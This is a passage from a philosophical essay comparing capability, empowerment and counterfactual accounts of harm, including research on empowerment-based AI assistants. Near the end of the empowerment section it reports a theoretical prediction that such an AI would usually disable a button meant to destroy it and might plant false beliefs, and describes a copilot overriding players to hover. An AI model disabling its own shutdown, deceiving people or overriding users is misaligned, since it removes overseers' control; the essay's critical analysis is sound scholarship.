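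Nussbaum also denies that a gain in one capability can make up for a shortfall in another. This makes it hard to say whether an act with mixed effects harms someone overall. Sen's approach is more flexible. Even with no weights at all, we can say that people are worse off if they lose something valuable and gain nothing. We can often say more with rough weights. Suppose a family's move costs their son two units of mobility and gains him one unit of education, on scales that everyone accepts. If mobility has weight *w* and education has weight 1 − *w*, he is worse off overall when

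2*w* > 1 − *w*,

which is true whenever *w* is more than a third. People who put the weight of mobility anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7 can therefore agree that the move harmed him overall. If their weights range from 0.2 to 0.6, they can't, and Sen saw nothing embarrassing in leaving some comparisons unsettled.

### Insecurity and losses that spread

In *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit add four items to Nussbaum's list of capabilities and, more importantly, account for risk. They understand disadvantage as a lack of genuine opportunities for secure functionings. An opportunity isn't genuine if taking it would require a person to sacrifice too much else, as when someone can pay for medical treatment only by selling her home. A functioning is insecure if the person is at too much risk of losing it.

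If a warehouse replaces permanent contracts with daily hiring, one worker may happen to get as many shifts as before over the next year, at the same pay. He may still put off moving to a better flat, or work with an injured back because he is afraid to miss a day. Wolff and de-Shalit count insecurity as a disadvantage in itself, partly because people often endanger one functioning to protect another. This seems a better explanation of why imposing a risk can be harmful than McFadzean's, which requires the bad outcome to happen in another branch of the universe. Wolff and de-Shalit's explanation is less convincing if the worker never learns about his new contract and never loses a shift.

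Wolff and de-Shalit call a disadvantage corrosive if it leads to others. An evicted tenant may have to move far from her job, lose the job too, and then become ill and stop seeing friends. A tenant with savings might find another flat within a week. Both lose the same thing at first, so a definition that ignored the later losses would make the two harms equal.

But it isn't obvious that the landlord is responsible for everything that follows. Letizia Paoli and Victoria Greenfield discuss a similar problem in *Harm: A Neglected Concept in Criminology*, where some "remote harms" come about only because other people make further choices. The tenant's employer, not the landlord, decided to dismiss her for being late to work. We can accept that she has lost her job, her health and her friends without attributing all of those losses to the landlord.

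### Who defines harm as lost capability?

Together, these ideas define an act as harmful if it reduces a person's secure, real opportunities to achieve ways of being or doing that they have reason to value, given their resources, personal traits and surroundings. Sen, Nussbaum, and Wolff and de-Shalit don't offer this definition. Sen was mainly concerned with living standards and equality, Nussbaum with minimal justice, and Wolff and de-Shalit with disadvantage. Unlike a theory of disadvantage, a theory of harm needs an event and a baseline. Someone born with a serious illness may be disadvantaged although nobody has harmed her, and a rich athlete who breaks an ankle has suffered a harm but probably isn't disadvantaged.

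The nearest thing to a capability theory of harm comes from criminal law. In 1991, Andreas von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg proposed judging the seriousness of crimes by their effect on the victim's living standard. Following Sen, they defined living standard as the economic means and non-economic capabilities for achieving a certain quality of life. As Paoli and Greenfield explain, von Hirsch and Jareborg considered four kinds of interest: physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, and privacy or autonomy. They used four levels of living standard to gauge how badly a crime affects each interest, then placed the crime in one of five bands, from grave to lesser harms.

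The scheme allows for social conditions. Von Hirsch and his colleagues later noted that burglary would matter less if we slept in tents and relied mostly on communal property. But the scheme rates crimes by their effect on a standard, imaginary victim, so it misses differences between victims, which are much of what makes the idea of capabilities useful. Stealing a pair of shoes and stealing a wheelchair may both count as theft of personal property, although the first victim can still get home and the second can't. Critics have also objected that the scheme lacks an underlying moral theory and a clear account of probability.

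A court awarding compensation can look at the actual victim. Loth argues in *Corrective and Distributive Justice in Tort Law* that compensation should restore the victim's autonomy, meaning their capabilities. That comes close to treating the injury as a loss of capability. The philosopher Rutger Claassen argues more generally in *Externalities as a basis for regulation* (2016) that the harm principle needs a theory of basic interests, which a list of capabilities might supply.

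### People who no longer want what they have lost

Sen objected to judging people's lives by their desires because deprivation changes what people desire. People who expect to be disappointed may stop wanting things they would still value, and their few remaining desires may be easy to satisfy. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. Happiness adapts too. In *Equality of What?*, his 1979 Tanner Lecture, Sen imagined a disabled person whose jolly disposition makes him as happy as anyone else, even though he can't move about as other people can.

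The capability definition correctly counts closing the school as a harm to the girl, even though she has learned not to want an education. If welfare consists in getting what one actually wants, the closure hardly harms her, and the less she wants an education, the less it harms her. I think this is the capability definition's clearest advantage over theories based on desire. McLeod and colleagues get a similar advantage by basing harm on needs instead of attitudes.

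But whether the girl loses anything depends largely on what it means to have reason to value something. Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko distinguish three interpretations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the first, she has reason to value an education only if she has reasoned that it is valuable. She may then lose nothing, because her upbringing may have convinced her that girls shouldn't study. Sen rightly separates valuing something from desiring it, but people's values can adapt as well as their desires. On the second, she has reason to value whatever she would value after proper reflection or public discussion. On the third, education can be valuable whatever she would conclude.

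Only the last two interpretations reliably count the closure as a harm, and the last one is open to the complaint that other people are deciding what is good for her. Begon's *Policy Without Paternalism* makes this complaint about Nussbaum. The complaint is weaker against a definition of harm based on capabilities than against one based on functionings, because an adult with access to education can still decline it. But welfare theorists can likewise define welfare by the desires people would have if they were well informed, or by a list of things that are good for anyone, so the example of the girl counts against only some welfare theories.

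The definition also applies less clearly to the upbringing than to the closure. While the school is open, the girl could attend if she chose, so teaching her not to want an education doesn't obviously take away her capability to get one. Nussbaum could answer that the teaching damages the girl's practical reason, which is on the list. That answer works if her parents prevented her from questioning what they told her, but less well if they left her fully able to reason and merely gave her modest ambitions.

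### Infants and people who cannot choose

Nussbaum, quoted by Brune, writes that capability "means opportunity to select". Newborns and many people with advanced dementia can't select anything, but starving them is still harmful. Capability theorists deal with this by turning to functionings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the general view that we have a duty to keep such people healthy and well nourished, whether or not they can choose to be. Some theorists think we owe children functionings first, and capabilities only as they grow up.

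If harm includes the loss of future capabilities, underfeeding a baby can count as harm because the baby may become an adult who can do less. But hunger also harms a baby who will die within the month, and a man with advanced dementia can be harmed even though he may have no future capabilities to protect.

If a nurse stops feeding this man, the harm is that he is no longer nourished. This matters most obviously because his life goes worse without food, as a welfare theorist would say. That explanation seems to apply to people who can choose as well. The poor woman in Sen's example has lost an opportunity, but her hunger is also bad for her in the same way as the man's.

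A capability theorist could reply that this was never in dispute, because the approach is a way of understanding well-being. With refined functionings, the theory can even treat everyone alike. Harming people then means depriving them of valuable functionings, including choice for anyone capable of it. This satisfies Bradley's requirement that a theory should identify what all harms have in common, but only by becoming a welfare theory, much like Wall's view that autonomy is one component of a good life. So I think a theorist who takes the fallback does concede that harm is a loss of welfare, but not that welfare is happiness or the satisfaction of desires, or that the right baseline is what would otherwise have happened.

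Sen distinguished the freedom to pursue one's own well-being from "agency freedom", the freedom to pursue whatever else one values. Agency freedom is harder to turn into a theory of welfare. A man might want to give up a promising career to campaign for global justice in dangerous countries, with no steady income. If the government confiscates his passport, he may keep his job and live longer and more comfortably. A welfare theorist may have to say that the government has benefited him on balance, even if it has also wronged him. On the capability definition, the government has harmed him by taking away an option he had reason to pursue, however much better his life goes at home. Infants don't have projects like this, so a capability theorist has no similar reason to disagree with a welfare theorist about them.

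## Empowerment: measuring options as control over the future

Autonomy theories and capability theories both rely on a judgement about which options are worth having. Empowerment, a measure of options from computer science, needs no such judgement. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who studied adaptive systems at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a goal that would suit any animal or robot, so that designers wouldn't have to invent a new one each time. Very different resources can all give an agent more options: sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around and reproduce, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities.

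Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's options by how much difference its actions make to what happens next. Simply counting the available actions would miss that two actions often have the same result, and that one action can have different results on different occasions. Counting still works in some games. Players of the board game Othello, for example, do better on average when they have more legal moves.

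### Five moves in a room

Suppose Ana is about to act, and Ben will see only the result. If each of her possible actions leads to a different result, Ben can work out exactly what she did. If they all lead to the same result, he learns nothing. The mutual information between Ana's action and the result is the average amount Ben learns, in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Writing A for the action and S′ for the resulting state,

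I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H(S′) is Ben's uncertainty about the result beforehand, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty he would still have if he knew what Ana was going to do.

How much Ben learns depends on Ana's habits as well as her situation. If he knows that she always stays where she is, the result tells him nothing new, even if she could have gone anywhere. Empowerment removes the effect of habit by taking the maximum over all the ways Ana could distribute probability among her actions:

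Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

s is her current state, A is now a sequence of n actions, and S′ is the state after the last action. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to results.

Ana stands on a grid of square cells, where she can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. In the middle of a large room, these five actions lead to five different cells. Ben learns most if she is equally likely to take each action, so her one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and leave her where she started, so her five actions have only three possible results and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When nothing depends on chance, empowerment is always the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. With two steps instead of one, Ana can reach 13 cells from the middle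 of the room and 6 from the corner, which gives 3.70 and 2.58 bits.

Ana's empowerment falls if the floor is slippery. Suppose she goes where she meant to nine times in ten, and otherwise slides into one of the five cells at random, possibly the one she intended. She then reaches the intended cell 92 per cent of the time and each of the others 2 per cent of the time, and her empowerment in the middle of the room falls from 2.32 bits to 1.76. If she slides half the time, it falls to 0.55 bits, which is less than she would have with a reliable choice between only two cells. If she always slides, her empowerment is zero, even though she may still end up in any of the five cells.

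Empowerment is therefore different from the number of places where a person might end up. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can remain accessible entirely because of what other people do. If a nurse wheels a patient into the garden every afternoon whatever the patient does, the patient has no control over going there, so the trip isn't one of the patient's options.

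### Harm as a fall in empowerment

This measure easily yields a definition of harm. An act harms someone if it leaves them with less empowerment than in the baseline situation, and the size of the harm is the difference in bits. Klyubin and colleagues didn't propose this definition, but Yang and colleagues come close. They say an AI assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander has less empowerment with that assistant around than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They use this definition to study how helping one person can disempower another.

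If the lodger could reliably have spent the evening in any of eight places, including her room, locking her in reduces her empowerment by 3 bits. Closing only the cinema reduces it by 0.19 bits. Because the measure is logarithmic, losing half of one's options is always a loss of one bit, and losing a single option is a larger loss for someone who has few. A person with two options loses one bit when one of them disappears, while a person with a thousand loses about 0.0014 bits. This result is sensible for the billionaire who loses a thousand dollars, since he can do very slightly less than before and so has suffered a very small harm.

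The definition gives a much worse result at the low end of the scale. A man so completely paralysed that nothing he does has any effect already has zero empowerment. No further act can reduce it, so killing him would not count as a harm.

Many later researchers leave out the maximum and use effective empowerment, the mutual information between actions and results given how the person actually behaves. Suppose Sen's man, who is fasting for religious reasons, is certain not to eat. When thieves empty his larder, his empowerment in the 2005 sense falls, because he could have eaten, but his effective empowerment over what he eats is zero both before and after the theft. A definition of harm meant to count options people don't use therefore needs the maximum.

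Empowerment also covers victims that are difficult for other option-based definitions to handle. It applies to anything that can act and register the results, so nobody has to decide whether a mouse or a newborn child can choose in the full sense. But a thermostat can switch a heater on or off and register the temperature, so it has some empowerment, and unplugging it would count as harm. The definition therefore needs a separate account of who or what can be harmed. Empowerment also doesn't measure how good the results are, so five dull cells count for more than three delightful ones.

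### Helping people without guessing their goals

Engineers had a more practical interest in empowerment, because a machine that helps people by working out what they want will sometimes guess wrong. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls several doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot thinks she wants door B and opens only that one. A robot that tried to increase her empowerment would open both B and C. Opening door A, which is too small for her, or door D, which leads to the same place as C, would not increase her empowerment further.

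Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and an assistant could move them. When the blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, an assistant that treated every cell as a possible goal succeeded in half of the trials. An assistant that considered only two possible goals always succeeded if one of them was the real goal, but only 55 per cent of the time if neither was. These assistants failed by moving a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal, so both remained stuck. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, although the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 with the two-goal assistant when one of its goals was right.

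They then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player shared the controls with a software copilot that couldn't see the flags. Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each position and gave the copilot an extra reward for variance in where the flights ended. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot, compared with 17 per cent with one trained without the extra reward. Variance is only a rough substitute for empowerment, since a craft blown about at random by the wind will also end up in many places. Du and colleagues note that the substitute assumes roughly equal noise everywhere.

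When the extra reward had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering keeps options open, because a craft in the air can still go to many more places than one on the ground, but the player wanted to land. People often use up options to get what they want, for example when they sign a lease or get married. A helper designed only to preserve options will sometimes stop people from using them.

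Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for measures that a helper could estimate just by watching. Their simplest measure counts the states that another agent, the leader, can reach within n steps. The second uses the entropy of those states, which is high when the leader is about equally likely to end up in any of many states. In a world without chance, this entropy equals effective empowerment. The third, which takes the least computation, uses only the unpredictability of the leader's next move.

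In one test, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead stood on it. In another test, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go. This protected the leader's options but kept the leader from the one thing it wanted. With a longer horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper stayed out of the way.

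In a more complicated game of tag, three helpers that tried to increase a fleeing agent's choice of moves protected it better than helpers that received the same score as the agent. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent's choices change at every step, while captures are rare, so the helpers learn less from them.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

These experiments used small artificial worlds. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to make effective empowerment easier to estimate in larger worlds. Their assistant earns a reward when the future can be predicted better from the human's and assistant's actions together than from the assistant's action alone.

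*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) then applied the idea to language models, which are programs that predict text. Language models can suggest code while a programmer types, but their suggestions often run too long. Even when the first line is what she wanted, the tenth may be based on a wrong guess, and she then has to find and delete it.

For the training data, another language model stood in for a human and attempted 4,138 programming problems. Ellis and colleagues cut each attempted solution at a random point and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text that came next, which falls as the continuation gets longer. They trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability was still above a threshold, and then stop. The assistant therefore learns to finish routine code and leave the next real decision to the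 programmer.

The connection with empowerment runs through the mutual information between what the programmer writes next and what the program later contains. This can't be greater than the uncertainty about what she writes next:

I(next text; later text) ≤ H(next text) ≈ −log p(next text).

If everyone can predict her next few words, typing them gives her little influence over the program, so the assistant may as well type them. But words that are hard to predict don't always give her much influence either. It may be hard to predict whether she will name a variable "total" or "amount", but the program will usually work the same way with either name. The approximation on the right is also rough, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. It replaces an average over everything she might have written with the estimated probability of what she did write, and the model that supplies the estimate isn't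 given the problem she is trying to solve.

Eighteen people compared the trained assistant with the same model without the training. The comparison model could suggest at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, without knowing which was which. Of the participants, 78 per cent thought they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's, and later deleted 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.91. The trained assistant's suggestions seemed more relevant to 61 per cent of participants, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

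The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it simply for that reason. In simulations where a language model played the programmer, the trained assistant helped solve 17.6 per cent of 554 problems, while the untrained one helped solve only 6.4 per cent even when limited to 10 tokens. This is some evidence that brevity isn't the whole explanation. The results support the policy of stopping at decision points. But everyone in these tests was trying to solve a problem that somebody else had set, so the results don't show whether programmers could bring about a wider range of things with the assistant's help.

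### Adding up power across people and time

Klyubin and colleagues' measure doesn't refer to goals and applies to one agent at a time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a replacement that an AI system could try to increase for everyone it affects. The replacement is inspired by Sen's capability approach, but it counts any condition of the world that somebody might want, rather than only the goals people have reason to value.

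For each possible goal g, the system estimates C(g), which is roughly the probability that a person would achieve the goal if she had it, with a discount for delay. The estimate uses a model of how people with that goal would behave, including their mistakes. The system then calculates the person's power:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all the possible goals, and ζ is a number greater than 1, for which Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, just as with empowerment.

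The exponent ζ makes unreliable options count for less. In an earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose one café lets Ana choose tea or coffee. Another lets her choose between two coin tosses, one for tea or coffee and one for water or lemonade. With ζ = 2, the first café gives 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit of power. At the second, she can get any of the four drinks with a probability of only one half, so the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits.

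Ana's empowerment is 1 bit in both cafés, because anyone who sees which drink she gets can tell which coin she picked. Noise lowers empowerment only when it makes the results of different actions overlap, as the slippery floor did. Heitzig and Potham's measure seems better here, because if Ana wants tea, she needs to be able to get it, and an onlooker's ability to work out which coin she picked doesn't help her.

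The next step combines the power of different people into an aggregate P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum now covers people and ξ is greater than zero. If ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate of 2. If one of them has 2 bits and the other has 4, they have the same total but the aggregate is only 1.68. The formula is especially protective of people who have very little. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses hers. With ξ = 1, no increase in the other person's power can make up for the loss, however large it is. With ξ = 3, even unlimited gains to seven other people who started with 1 bit each would not be enough. Heitzig and Potham recognise that this may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to the idea of minimal individual rights. Few option-based theories give any rule for weighing one person's losses against another's gains, so it is useful to have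 one this explicit.

The system also has to consider the future. Its final objective is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ].

Pₜ is the aggregate at time t, and the sum runs over the present and all later times. The discount γ, which is between 0 and 1, gives later times less weight. A larger η makes it harder for times when Pₜ is high to make up for times when it is low. E averages over possible futures, and a larger ρ makes the system more averse to uncertainty. The system tends to choose actions that lead to a higher L, but doesn't always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham expect the formula to miss some aspects of power, and maximizing L could damage those aspects.

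They work out, without experiments, what such a system would do in several simple imaginary cases. In one, the system chooses how many options to offer someone who makes mistakes. If β describes how reliably she picks what she wants, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). A person who would pick correctly between two options 95 per cent of the time has a β of about 3, so with ζ = 2 the system would offer her 19. A system that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as it could. Too many options can plausibly reduce a person's power, but the formula's answer is odd, because with 19 options she would get the one she wanted only about 53 per cent of the time.

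In another case, the system asks for confirmation before obeying an order, in case the person gave it by mistake. If people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and the discount for delay is 1 per cent per step, the system asks once. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, asking once raises the person's discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking again would lower it slightly, because it adds delay and she might cancel a correct order by mistake.

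The system would also make binding promises about its own behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham expect it to follow social norms for much the same reason, and usually to divide resources equally. It would give someone the means to hurt themselves only if it thought they most probably wouldn't do so, because an injury would reduce their later power. Heitzig and Potham also warn that it might give people false beliefs about one another when this helped those people achieve their goals.

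The most awkward prediction concerns two buttons, one that pauses the system and one that destroys it. The system would usually leave the pause button working, unless people were likely to press it too often or relied too heavily on the system's help. In most cases it would disable the destroy button, because destroying the system would permanently deprive people of that help. Like the hovering copilot, it would stop its owner from using an option, in this case scrapping the machine, because she would have fewer options afterwards. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable. If harm is defined as lost power, disabling the button would not harm the owner overall, although she might reasonably think that the decision was hers.

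### What the number depends on

Anyone who calculates empowerment has to make several choices first, even though the measure looks more objective than a list of valuable options. One choice is how far ahead to look, which can determine whether a policy such as compulsory schooling counts as a harm.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) objects that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and shows that empowerment may never converge as the horizon grows. Suppose a night watchman starts in a hall, walks into either of two corridors, returns to the hall, and repeats this until morning. His empowerment is 1 bit over any odd number of steps, because he could end up in either corridor, and zero over any even number, because he always ends up in the hall. Klyubin and colleagues allow for measuring everything the agent perceives along the way instead of only at the last moment.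 That would solve this problem, but it would also count two routes to the same place as different results.

Choosing a horizon is also a problem in practice. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested Du and colleagues' method on the door and the dead end, with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The helper opened the door only with a horizon of 3, but with that horizon it also blocked the corridor, so none of the three worked in both tests. They suspect this was partly because the method's substitute for empowerment did not separate the helper's empowerment from the leader's.

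The result also depends on which differences between states count. If the description of a table includes its exact shade, the carpenter's thirty tins of varnish give him log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, of empowerment over how it looks. If it doesn't, the choice of tin adds nothing. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that an agent with only location sensors has empowerment only over its future location. If we measured a person's empowerment that way, gagging them would not reduce it. Measuring empowerment therefore turns the problem of how finely to describe options into a problem of how to describe the world, without solving it.

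Klyubin and colleagues define S′ as what the agent's sensors register after its actions, not the whole state of the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, therefore describe empowerment as a measure of the options "available and visible to the organism". In one of the 2005 experiments, an agent with the same five moves as Ana moved on an endless grid with a signal at its centre, and a program searched for the sensor that would give it the most empowerment over four moves. The best sensor gave 4.32 bits at the centre, equivalent to 20 distinguishable results, and 2.81 bits far from it, equivalent to 7. The agent could reach the same number of cells from both places, but far from the centre it could distinguish fewer of them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, likewise found that changing an agent's sensors and actions changed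 which parts of a grid gave it the most empowerment.

This makes a poor definition of harm, though it is a reasonable way to design a robot. Suppose a woman writes every month to a prisoner who isn't allowed to reply, and a clerk secretly starts burning her letters. Nothing she will ever perceive depends on whether the letters arrive, so her empowerment in the 2005 sense is unchanged. Yet she can no longer comfort the prisoner. To count her loss, a theorist has to measure her influence over the world itself and decide which features of the world to include.

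Heitzig and Potham face the same difficulty with goals. They point out that some goals may have many more variations than others, which would distort the sum, and they suggest treating each possible state of the world as one goal. But that works only if someone has already divided the world into states sensibly.

Finally, the result can depend on assumptions about the person. Klyubin and colleagues' maximum assumes someone who could use any available sequence of actions, however complicated, so it credits a beginner at chess with as much control as a grandmaster would have in the same position. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by modelling people's mistakes, but then a low opinion of someone's competence can justify giving them less choice. With ζ = 2, the best number of options under their formula is 19 for a person with a β of 3 and only 2 for a person with a β of 1. If a waiter takes 17 dishes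 off a menu of 19, he reduces the power of a customer with a β of 3 and increases the power of one with a β of 1. Whether he has harmed a particular customer therefore depends on how good she is at choosing, and a waiter who underestimates her will wrongly think he has helped her.

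## Harm as being made worse off

If a waiter takes 17 dishes off a menu of 19, his customer has fewer options, but a welfare theorist would judge harm by whether she had a worse evening. On this view, he hasn't harmed her if she orders the soup she would have ordered anyway and enjoys it just as much, but he has harmed her slightly if he removed the dish she would have loved. This test doesn't require a measure of how good she is at choosing.

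The counterfactual comparative account applies this reasoning to every kind of harm, by comparing how well off a person is with how well off they would have been without the event. Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, states the account in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. An event harms you overall if you are better off in the world without it that is most like the actual one. The size of the harm is how much better off you are there.

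The counterfactual account explains the harm of death better than most of its rivals. A dead woman isn't in pain or any other bad condition, but on this account her death harms her if she would otherwise have had more good years. If her remaining years would have been agony, her death benefits her. Killing a completely paralysed man can also harm him, although he has no empowerment left to lose. The account also covers babies, mice and the victims of earthquakes without special provisions.

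The account is also compatible with different theories of welfare. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes, can accept it, and so can someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves. Because of this neutrality, the account alone can't settle whether closing a school harms a girl who has learned not to want an education. In *Harm: The counterfactual comparative account*, De Villiers-Botha (2018) calls the neutrality illusory, since people already rely on views about well-being when they judge what is harmful.

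### Golf clubs and failures to benefit

Ben Bradley objects that the account confuses harming people with failing to benefit them. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them for himself. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harms Robin by keeping them.

Hanna replies that the account doesn't count every failure to benefit as a harm. Suppose Batman briefly considers giving Robin his car and decides against it. If he hadn't made that decision, he might have kept dithering or never had the idea, and Robin still wouldn't have the car. The golf clubs are different because Batman was going to give them to Robin.

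In that case, Hanna thinks, Batman does harm Robin a little. Stealing medicine that someone is bringing to a dying patient harms the patient, so preventing a benefit can be harmful. The Joker likewise harms Robin by preventing him from getting the clubs. The Joker's persuasion affects Robin only by changing Batman's mind, so if it harms Robin, Batman's change of mind must harm him too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they disapprove of it. Anyone who still finds the harm too trivial can add a minimum size to the definition, but that wouldn't exclude a case in which Batman was about to give Robin a fortune and changed his mind.

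The argument is fairly persuasive, but it makes harm depend on how generous the agent was beforehand. It implies that an uncle who firmly decides to pay for his niece's studies and then changes his mind harms her, while an equally rich uncle who never considered paying does not harm his niece, although neither niece gets any money. Option-based definitions have the same problem if they use the same baseline, because the first niece also has fewer options than she would have had if her uncle had paid.

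### When something worse was coming

Preemption, in which one harmful event prevents another that would have done similar damage, causes more trouble for the account. In another of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died at almost the same moment anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him.

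Hanna accepts that the heart attack didn't harm Batman overall, unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have. But he still counts it as a pro tanto harm, because it was painful and belonged to a group of events that together deprived Batman of the rest of his life. Batman would have lived if neither the heart attack nor the cannonball had threatened him. The same explanation works when two people shoot a man at once and either shot would have killed him. This seems reasonable, since if Batman had known he was about to die either way, he would have had no reason apart from the pain to mind which of the two killed him.

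Alastair Norcross devised a harder case. The basketball coach Bobby Knight gets angry with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight has been taking anger management classes, and if he hadn't used what he learned there, he would have dismembered Phil. The choking therefore left Phil better off than he would otherwise have been. Bradley objects that on this account a man can turn his assaults into benefits by becoming a lunatic who would otherwise do something much worse.

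For Hanna, the answer depends on how much control Knight had. If choking Phil was the only way Knight could stop himself from dismembering him, the choking did benefit Phil. But if Knight acted freely, he could have left Phil alone. Hanna therefore proposes comparing a free act with the closest world in which the agent doesn't freely perform an act of that type. The agent's fundamental intention determines the type. Knight intended both to hurt Phil and to restrain himself, but the intention to hurt Phil is fundamental because it explains both what Knight did and what he would have done instead. If Knight hadn't tried to hurt Phil at all, Phil would have been fine, so the choking harmed him.

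Immerman offers a counterexample in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. Suppose Knight also has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If he hadn't been trying to hurt Phil, he would have hit him with the bat to improve him, and Phil would have suffered even more. Hanna's comparison then implies that the choking did no harm. Hanna suspects that an agent whose intentions would have changed in this way lacks control over what he does, but a deluded man may be fully able to stop himself from using the bat.

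Norcross thought that calling an act harmful compares it with whatever alternative the conversation makes salient, and he concluded that harm can't play a basic role in ethics. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) defends the standard account against him and holds that many facts about who harmed whom are secure.

### Comparing an act with doing nothing

Phil's natural complaint is that Knight should have left him in peace. Immerman builds on this complaint by defining harm as leaving someone worse off than if you had done nothing at all. On this definition, Knight harms Phil, whatever else he might have done to him. The definition also avoids counting some benefits as harms. I might cheer up a sad friend with kind words when I would otherwise have cheered her up even more by taking her out for a meal. The counterfactual account implies that my kind words harmed her. Immerman's definition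 implies that they didn't, because she would have been worse off if I had done nothing.

But the definition fails when someone does two things at once. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025) describes a case in which Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Alexander would have kicked Brian even if he hadn't sung. Suppose the kick lowers Brian's welfare by 10 and the song raises it by 4. Brian ends up at −6, but he would have been at 0 if Alexander had done nothing to him. Immerman's definition therefore implies that the singing harmed Brian, which is absurd.

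If the kick costs 4 and the song is worth 10, the victim ends up at 6, and the definition implies that the kick was harmless. The ordinary counterfactual account gets both cases right, because it compares each act with what would have happened without that act.

An obvious repair is to consider each act alone. Singing alone would have been better for Brian than doing nothing, and kicking alone would have been worse. Johansson and Risberg reply with the case of a woman who injects a patient with two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together but enormous pain separately. The repaired definition implies that each injection harms the patient, even though the patient feels only the pleasure. One could instead assess all of an agent's acts toward a person together, but then the definition no longer identifies which acts were harmful.

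Neglect causes a further difficulty if we take the baseline literally. A father who never feeds his baby does nothing, so the baby is no worse off than if his father had done nothing.

### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

These objections concern rather special cases, which Wingårdh (2026) thinks limits their force. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, he argues that these accounts get most standard cases wrong too, because in most of them it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he wouldn't have been.

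*Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* (Pitcovski and Peet, 2022) gives a related argument that shows how this could happen. Ruth is driving through the woods and plans to toss a coin at the next junction. If it lands heads, she will turn right and probably find treasure. If it lands tails, she will turn left, and a gang will probably kidnap and enslave her. She dies before she reaches the junction. The possible worlds where the coin lands heads are no closer to the actual world than those where it lands tails, so there is no definite answer to whether her death harmed her.

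Pitcovski and Peet find that acceptable for Ruth. But some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply that almost anything has a tiny chance of happening. When someone dies at 20, they have a good life in most of the closest worlds where they survive, but in a few, a freak event damages their brain and leaves them in constant pain. On the standard theory, a claim about what would have happened is true only if it holds in all the closest worlds, so it is not definitely true that dying at 20 harmed them. The same reasoning applies to almost any other harm.

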